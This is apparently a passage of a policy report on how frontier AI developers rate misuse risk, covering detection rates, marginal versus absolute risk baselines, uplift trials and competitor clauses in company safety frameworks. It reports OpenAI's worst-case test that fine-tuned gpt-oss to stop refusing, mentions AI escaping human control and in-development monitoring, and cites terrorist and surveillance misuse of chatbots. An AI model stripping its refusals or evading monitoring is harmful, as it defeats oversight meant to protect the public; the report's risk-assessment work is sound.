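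The interviews are better evidence that Boko Haram used chatbots than that chatbots made it more capable, because former fighters may exaggerate or misremember and there is no identical group without chatbots to compare it with. They fit Subrahmanian's view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) that AI "will not transform terrorism overnight" but will lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning. The case gives a developer rating biological risk reason to think somewhat more about intent, but it does not show that a terrorist group can now make a biological weapon.

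### Why counts mislead

If a developer counts such cases each quarter, the count will depend on how well people look for them. Suppose 200 groups misuse a model one year and its developer detects 20 of them (10%). The next year only 150 groups misuse it, but the developer has improved its monitoring and detects 30 (20%). The count has risen by 50% even though the number of groups misusing the model has fallen by 25%.

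Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They say better detection may have contributed. They also chose only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may not resemble the rest. Actors were asking for more help with tasks inside networks they had already entered, which gives some independent support for a real change. The rise is a reason for concern, but a developer should not conclude that the threat grew by the same proportion, about 70%.

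The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of actors. In September, Anthropic described two linked Iranian units that held 16 accounts between them, and a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. Counting techniques doesn't identify the most dangerous actor either. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, but used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk actors.

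ICCT has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. Publicity raises such counts by giving would-be attackers the idea of using a chatbot and by leading police and journalists to look for chatbot use in every case. Counts will also rise as more people use chatbots for everyday questions, because more plotters will have used one too, even if it made no difference to their plans.

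The same discovery can also be counted several times. HSToday, The Decoder, ADF Magazine and MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) all describe the same 27 former Boko Haram members. Incident databases may add another entry. For example, an automated monitor created OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) from a press article. A developer should trace each report to its original evidence before counting it.

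Downloaded models have the opposite effect, because no developer can see how they are used. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on similar closed models and checks on modified versions that people post online, but concede that these do not fully make up for what developers cannot see. In one case from Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic could ban the consultant, but this would not affect the finished system, which runs on local models. If he had also built it with a downloaded model, Anthropic would probably never have known about it. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in some areas, so a falling count on closed services could mean that attackers have stopped or that some have switched to open-weight models.

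### How much a quiet quarter is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a capable actor is currently trying to use AI for a certain kind of attack. A quarter passes and nobody reports such an actor. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the revised estimate:

**chance an actor is active after a quiet quarter = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]**

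Here p is the earlier estimate and d is the chance that someone would have detected and reported an active actor during the quarter. The formula assumes no false alarms. If d is 30%, the result is 0.07 ÷ 0.97, or about 7%. If d is 5%, it is 0.095 ÷ 0.995, or about 9.5%, which is almost no change.

The developer learns more from several quarters without a detection than from one, but only if each quarter gives a fresh chance of detection. An actor who works entirely on a downloaded model may be as invisible in the fourth quarter as in the first. The last row of the table assumes that half of such actors are invisible in this way and the rest face a 30% chance of detection each quarter.

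| Chance of detecting an active actor | After one quiet quarter | After four quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% each quarter | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| 5% each quarter | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| 30% for half of actors, none for the rest | 8.6% | 6.4% |

In the last row, the estimate would never fall below about 5.3%, however long the silence lasted. New actors can also appear. With a 5% chance of detection, a 0.5% chance that an actor started during the quarter would bring the estimate back to 10%.

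A developer therefore needs an estimate of d before it can treat the absence of detected misuse as evidence of low risk. It could ask staff to imitate attackers without warning the monitoring team, and record how many the team finds. It could also compare its list of detected groups with a partner's. If the partner independently found 15 groups misusing the developer's model, and the developer had already found 3 of them, the developer's detection rate would be about 20%. Both methods probably overestimate the rate, because staff are less practised at hiding than a state service, and two companies tend to find the same careless groups.

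Reports also arrive late. Juelich interviewed former Boko Haram members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, and they said they had begun using AI years before, so members were using it during many quarters when they appeared not to be. Her study came out in July 2026. She told MCAC that it is generally hard to get people to talk about the subject, and that nearly a decade of work on the group had made the interviews possible.

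One quarter without detected activity should not change a risk rating. Even at a 30% detection rate, it lowers a 10% estimate that an actor is active only to 7%, a change smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of this kind. Four such quarters could justify a lower estimate for actors who depend on the developer's own closed service, provided the developer has measured the detection rate and nothing else has changed. For actors who can use downloaded models, a lack of detected activity should barely change the estimate. A credible report deserves much more weight. If false alarms occur in 1% of the quarters when nobody is active, a report at the 30% detection rate raises the estimate from 10% to about 77%.

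### The strongest plausible actor sets the security level

Expected harm from misuse adds up over many actors, but a single thief who steals the model's weights has a permanent copy and can pass it on. Security that stops a thousand amateurs is no help if a state intelligence service gets through, so a developer has to plan for the strongest attacker it can reasonably expect.

The research organisation RAND has a widely used scale of five security levels (SL) for protecting models from theft by increasingly capable attackers. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who make opportunistic attempts, and SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand the ordinary operations of leading state cyber institutions, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. These levels do not exactly match the four tiers of Tse and colleagues, because stealing a model and modifying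 one require different skills.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly ties its industry-wide recommendations to the kind of attacker. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it focuses on individuals and fairly small teams, and calls for precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, it recommends that even well-resourced groups be unlikely to succeed. That would probably mean security roughly at SL4, but under the policy the level depends on "the strongest and most plausible threat actors" outside a credible governance regime.

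Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. For models that could help create new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard, which was designed for the lower threshold, but it does not promise SL4.

Evidence about threat actors helps establish whether an attacker is "plausible", since a state may be able to steal a model but have no interest in doing so. The Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's September report, whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage, stole a complete set of proprietary software for a drone's vision system. The same report attributes large covert campaigns to copy Claude's abilities to seven Chinese AI companies. Those companies collected the model's answers and did not steal its weights, but the cases still show that state-linked hackers take valuable software and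 that well-funded organisations badly want frontier models' capabilities. It would be hard to argue that an SL4 attacker is implausible.

The absence of detected attempts to steal model weights is especially weak evidence of low risk, because the actors who could defeat strong security are also the best at avoiding detection. A developer should not choose a lower security level on that basis. A credible agreement could at least partly justify a lower level. Under Anthropic's recommendations for models that automate AI research, developers bound by an enforced safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, but they would still have to defend against everyone outside the regime.

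## Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Even a developer that knew exactly what attackers could download, and how many of them wanted to do serious harm, would still have to decide what its risk rating describes. It could rate the whole danger or only the part that its own model adds:

**absolute risk = R(world with the model)**

**marginal risk = R(world with the model) − R(baseline world)**

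R is the expected harm per year from one kind of attack that models of this class can help with. The baseline world is the one the developer chooses for comparison, such as one where it never releases the model.

Some invented figures show how much absolute and marginal risk can differ. Attacks of a certain kind would cost $30 million a year if nobody had capable AI, and they cost $90 million now that anyone can download a capable model. A developer then releases a closed model of similar ability with good filters, and the cost rises to $92 million. The absolute risk is $92 million a year. The marginal risk is $2 million if the baseline is the world just before the release, but $62 million if the baseline is a world without capable AI.

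Marginal risk can't be high when absolute risk is near zero, because the harm a model adds can't exceed the total harm. But it can be negative. In the earlier example of a comparable open-weight release, marginal risk was minus $15 million a year in the case where defenders made the best use of the new model.

Absolute and marginal risk are about the same when a danger is entirely new, because the baseline is then about zero. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of AI systems that escape human control. For existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, they usually prefer limits on marginal risk.

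### The baselines in use

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists four kinds of baseline that people use for frontier models.

| Baseline | What the developer asks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, or the AI of an earlier date such as 2023 | How much worse are things than before? | Includes harm that other companies' models already make possible |
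| Human experts | Is the model as good as a skilled person? | Few attackers have a willing expert |
| The developer's previous model | What does the new version add? | Starts again with every release |
| A competitor's model, often the riskiest available | What could attackers not do already? | Rises whenever anyone releases something more dangerous |

The human baseline measures skill, so a developer can't use it alone to estimate how much harm a model would add. A model that is only as skilled as a virologist could still add a great deal of risk, because most virologists would refuse to help a terrorist and the model might not.

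A fixed baseline date makes results from different years comparable, but the Frontier Model Forum sees two problems with it. A developer that holds to a 2023 standard may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice of baseline to two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the invented example, marginal risk is $62 million against the pre-AI baseline and $2 million against the post-AI baseline, so outsiders learn very little from a report of "low marginal risk" unless the developer names its baseline.

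Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent in stating which type they used. Some wording allows either reading. Amazon, for instance, looks for help beyond "existing tools, such as internet search", and Williams and colleagues note that these tools might include other models. Anthropic was clearer about its first assessment, before safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that this assessment used a fixed 2023 baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* implies a post-AI baseline by defining the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the increase beyond the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

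Koessler and colleagues also ask whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models or only its competitors' models. Including the company's own models would make this year's release look safer if the company took a large risk last year.

### Novices with and without AI

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory used a pre-AI baseline. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that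 together represent the skills needed to produce a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had more people reach each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

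Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit anything from a modest loss to more than a doubling. The trial had less statistical power than intended because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the completion rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

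For the core tasks alone, the pooled estimate was a multiplier of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Applying these multipliers to the internet group's 6.6% success rate gives about two extra successes per hundred novices, and about nine at the upper limit.

A low result against a pre-AI baseline is more reassuring than a low result against a post-AI one, because if all the available models together add little, none of them can be adding much. Participants in the trial could switch freely between models, so it can't separate one company's contribution from another's, but the combined result still limits how large each contribution could be.

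This reassuring result goes out of date quickly, though, because the study used models from mid-2025. In addition, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, so the study's success rates do not apply to a real attack.

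### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI needed a different comparison in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model. Other companies had already published capable models, so OpenAI wanted to know what one more would add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

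| Compared with | Biology | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | One point better on one of four in-house tests, worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Never better |
| Open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |

On the external biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. Without the extra training and a web browser, gpt-oss had little advantage, because on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small, and the findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

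The comparison with o3 is mainly useful for judging the absolute level of risk. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High capability level in both areas, so a model that was weaker on average would probably fall below that level too. But o3 is less suitable as a baseline for marginal risk. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most help an attacker could get by bypassing the public product's safeguards. Real attackers probably had less help than that before gpt-oss came out.

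The open-weight comparison errs in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. This makes their finding of a small increase in biological capability more convincing. The study has no open-weight comparison for cyberattack. Its results there are reassuring because absolute capability was low, with no model completing any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

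### Why developers measure the difference

A developer can decide only what happens to its own model. If it withholds that model and attackers use an equally good one instead, it has prevented little harm, however high the absolute risk. Marginal risk isolates the effect of the developer's decision. Williams and colleagues criticise comparisons with competitors but still call the general approach sensible.

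Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability. Researchers can, however, give two groups the same task and compare the results. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for comparison in *MARIA* when an organisation replaces an existing process with AI, because the true outcomes are often delayed or unknown.

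This second argument is weaker than it looks. In the simplest case, a model changes only an attacker's chance of success, from p₀ to p₁. With N capable actors who try and D as the damage per success after defences have done their work, the results are:

**ratio of the two risks = p₁ ÷ p₀**

**marginal risk = N × D × (p₁ − p₀)**

Researchers can estimate the ratio experimentally without knowing N or D. But the marginal risk depends on both, so if the estimate of N is ten times too low, the estimate of marginal risk will be too. A developer that reports only the ratio leaves out N and D, which are harder to estimate.

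The hard part matters because Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms. They point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If one cause kills a million people a year and another kills 20, a 5% increase means 50,000 extra deaths from the first and one from the second.

Under a long-standing rule in European transport regulation, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This prevents a series of new systems from each being slightly worse than the last. But a new railway system often replaces an old one, while a new AI model usually joins the others already in use. Two equally safe models could therefore each satisfy the rule and still cause more accidents together than one would alone.

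Other industries set absolute limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### How small increases add up

Risk creep is a large rise in total risk from steps that each looked small. A post-AI baseline allows it because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If eight successive releases each raise risk by 10%, total risk grows by a factor of 1.1⁸, or about 2.1.

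| Release | Total risk (start = 100) | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 77% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |

If eight successive releases each raised risk by 10% over the one before, a rule that permits increases of up to 10% would allow all eight as long as the baseline moved with each release. If the baseline stayed at the level before the first release, the same rule would block the second. A limit of 50% above that fixed baseline would block the fifth, which would bring the total increase to 61%.

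AI researcher David Krueger points out in a 2026 post, *marginal risk is bs*, that a developer can also deliberately get round such a rule by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. One release that raised risk by 114% would fail the test, but eight smaller releases that led to the same result would each pass. A yearly limit on the increase would close this loophole for a single company, though Krueger had not seen anyone propose one. It would not be enough for an industry, because if ten companies each add 1% a month, total risk grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

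The calculation assumes that every release adds risk, which may not be true of a fifth model with much the same abilities as the previous four. Better defences could also reduce the total. The calculation shows how much risk can build up under a test that permits small increases, but it doesn't establish that risk has doubled since any particular date.

But a developer would struggle to notice if it had. The novice trial could not distinguish a multiplier of 1.1 from no effect, or rule out one of 2.6, so eight successive rises of 10% could each go undetected in a trial of that size. The baseline has certainly moved for cyberattacks. OpenAI found that no model in its study could complete a simulated network attack without hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 completed some of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. The tests differ, but a developer that compares its next model with GLM-5.3 is using a much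 higher baseline of risk than OpenAI did.

Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem in their own study. They warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach high or critical levels without any clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Ziosi and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, partly because companies use different baselines and their results can't be added up. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could partly do this by recording two marginal risk figures for each model, one against a fixed date and one against the riskiest model available. If the first keeps rising while the second stays small, risk is growing through a series of small increases.

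### Krueger's reckless laboratories

Krueger's main objection is moral. Krueger imagines a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its managers then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks the other laboratory's carelessness obviously does not make the managers' conduct acceptable, and that AI developers should not get to use the same excuse.

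The example is less damaging to marginal analysis than it seems. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, each laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and together they have a 21.4% chance. The second laboratory therefore adds ten percentage points, nearly as much as the first. Its marginal risk, correctly calculated, is very large, so its managers cannot justify the danger on either absolute or marginal grounds. Marginal risk can be small when one model substitutes for another, as may happen when an attacker needs only one good tool, but the risks of accidents at separate laboratories mostly add up.

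Krueger also asks whether people in other fields reason this way. According to Williams and colleagues, this occasionally happens in biosecurity, where the added risk of one more laboratory working with a virus may seem fairly low if several already do, while work on a new pathogen is harder to justify. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so someone other than the laboratory can limit the total risk.

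One commenter on the post replied that Krueger had attacked a view nobody holds, since people who build advanced AI do so because they expect to improve the odds of a good future, not because their marginal risk is small. Krueger answered that the objection was to using marginal risk as an institutional standard, whatever individuals believe. That answer is fair, because several companies' safety frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models.

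Another reply challenged Krueger's arithmetic. Krueger had argued that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least a third to a tenth of the total, which is still far too much if the total is a serious chance of human extinction. The commenter imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone. In this scenario, the first to succeed decides the outcome and has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe.

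| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds only 2.9 points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger conceded that the original estimate was too simple and works better when the risks are small, as in the monthly laboratory example. Krueger also noted that developers use similar technology, so their failures may not be independent, and that more competitors may encourage everyone to take more risks.

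The commenter's arithmetic was right, but it shows why marginal risk can't be the only measure. The three developers are identical, so each can truthfully say that withdrawing would lower the risk by only 2.9 points. Their marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, while the chance of catastrophe is 89%. The remaining 80 or so points appear in no developer's rating, and the developers could remove them only by acting together. The commenter acknowledged that the calculation leaves out joint action. Koessler and colleagues describe how the reasoning can make matters worse, because if each company includes its rivals' expected future models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

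Courts have met a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine operator could have prevented the illness by protecting its workers, so each could claim that its marginal contribution was zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

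## What safety frameworks allow when a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some developers' safety frameworks say in advance what the company may do if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. This competitor clause is often a sentence or a footnote, but it can determine whether the rest of the framework still binds the company. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, treats this situation very differently from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026.

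| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No competitor clause |
| What the company must show | How rivals compare, and why going ahead is worthwhile | Overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | Safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
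| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| What becomes public | A Risk Report, with redactions | The fact that it changed its safeguards | A report on the model, with results for comparable models |
| Can a rival's conduct raise safeguards? | Yes, in three situations | Not under the clause | No specific rule |

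### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help stop it. Anthropic would also have had to consult governments.

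In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

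The new wording covered situations that were far more ordinary. A company that published a model able to help amateurs make a known biological weapon might have met the test even if no catastrophe was imminent. As Williams and Freund point out, all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Many people nevertheless took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

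Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise. It now separates its plans as a company, which it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic says it made the change because if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

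Anthropic's old policy promised strong safeguards for future models but let the company lower them if competitors did less. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic's existing protections stayed in place. The change weakened its promises about future models. For example, security against theft by states went from a commitment to a recommendation.

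The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is especially wide for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no group, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The argument should also cover insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models and safeguards, and a published report with outside review. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

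In return, Anthropic has committed to being open about absolute risk. In its Risk Reports, it must analyse the residual risk from each kind of threat and acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. When Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead in a high-risk industry, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

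If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the report also needs approval from Anthropic's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic does not define "major role", so its executives could treat the comparison with competitors as supporting evidence and avoid the extra votes, though they would still have to publish the comparison.

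An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors, and all of them can raise Anthropic's safeguards. Two apply only to models that reach the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed.
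- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if needed.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix has no entry for competitors with weak safeguards, the case that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic's duty to delay while it leads ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it pauses for three months and a rival with weak safeguards catches up, it may resume even without a strong argument that its model is safe. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might also pause in other circumstances, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but that isn't a commitment.

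### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's clause deals directly with a careless rival. It applies when another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability, in an area such as biology or cyberattack, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
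- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so are stricter than that phrase suggests, but some of them are easy to meet. For example, if a rival's filters stopped 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 25% and still be more protective. Almost any filter would be more protective than the safeguards on an open-weight model, which anyone can remove. The main constraint is therefore the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met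 that condition.

A competitor's model can also influence OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether the safeguards for each dangerous model are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how well those companies safeguard their models. OpenAI doesn't say whether a higher baseline should make the committee more lenient or more cautious, and it doesn't promise to disclose when the comparison has affected a decision.

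OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, contains no competitor clause. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce that risk. A competitor's release would not affect one of the biology thresholds, because OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021.

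The clause still applies alongside the new document, since OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But the legal framework could block a change that the clause allows, at least for risks that both documents cover.

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattack and still cited the 2025 version of the framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify its newer safety practices for training.

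### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

For about seven months, Google DeepMind had a broader clause than either Anthropic or OpenAI. In February 2025, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It set no conditions like OpenAI's and did not promise to announce a change. The release of DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese open-weight model, two weeks earlier may have been one reason for the addition.

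Google DeepMind removed the sentence in September 2025. It kept a statement that certain safeguards benefit society much less unless other developers adopt them too, and it presents those safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind could still use this statement to argue against adopting a burdensome safeguard alone, but it no longer explicitly makes its conduct depend on what its rivals do.

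Meta's 2025 framework had no clause about competitors, but a rival's model could affect whether Meta counted its own as dangerous. Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could lead to catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that "uniquely" was unclear. On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could each fall below the threshold because the other existed.

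In April 2026, Meta changed its main standard to whether a model could "substantially contribute" to such an attack, meaning it would be a material factor. Several models can each be a material factor, so Meta's model can now meet the standard even if a rival's released model also does. Meta also looks for outcomes that people could not achieve without general-purpose AI, so competitors' releases cannot raise the baseline.

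However, the baseline in Meta's experiments may already include AI, because Meta defines an uplift study as one that compares people using its model with people who have only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Even if such a study found only a small difference, Meta's model could still be a material factor.

The new standard covers more models, but Meta has relaxed the responses it prescribes. The response at the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In both cases, Meta may now proceed if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

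When Microsoft grades a model under its 2025 framework, it considers what the model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Another developer's release could therefore lower the grade of an unchanged Microsoft model. Amazon's reference to existing tools, which might include other companies' models, could have the same effect. Neither company has a separate clause with conditions like OpenAI's, so a rival's release could affect either company's decisions without public notice.

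### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must protect their most capable models against theft and unauthorised access. This duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It is harder to apply when the open-weight model is better at some things and worse at others. For example, a closed model could score below Kimi K3 overall and still be more useful to a hacker. The Code refers to a model's capabilities in general and doesn't clearly settle this case, so a cautious signatory would claim the exemption only if a single open-weight model were more capable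 in every risk area. Read literally, the Code does not exempt a closed model that only equals an open one.

The Code has no matching exemption for filters, refusal training and other safeguards against misuse. Signatories must keep the systemic risks (roughly, the large-scale harms) "stemming from" their models acceptable by criteria they set themselves. A company might argue that if an attacker could get the same help from a free model, the harm does not stem from its own model. A regulator could reply that the drafters exempted security and chose not to exempt misuse safeguards. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but the wording does not rule out the company's reading.

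Signatories can also do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI, for example, would not consider it necessary to update its report on such a model. But the reference model must have acceptable risks, so a developer can't qualify by comparing its model with a competitor's dangerous one.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which careful developers fall behind reckless ones, had "not yet arisen". It had rewritten its policy in February to prepare for that situation, apparently without ever using the exception in the old version.

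When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August 2026, the model's attack skills and weak refusals may well have been enough for OpenAI to invoke the clause. But a week later, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra.

OpenAI had already slowed its own work that month, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical, it paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitored. OpenAI was worried about what its own models might do during development, and a competitor's weaker safeguards don't reduce that risk.

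The lack of announcements is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its formal clause, since it promised to acknowledge any such change. It is much weaker evidence about the informal comparisons, because outsiders might never learn that a rival's model had changed a decision by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or lowered a Microsoft grade.

### GovAI's assessment of Anthropic's change

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act. They doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying deployment will have the same effect. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they saw the loss as smaller than some other critics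 did.

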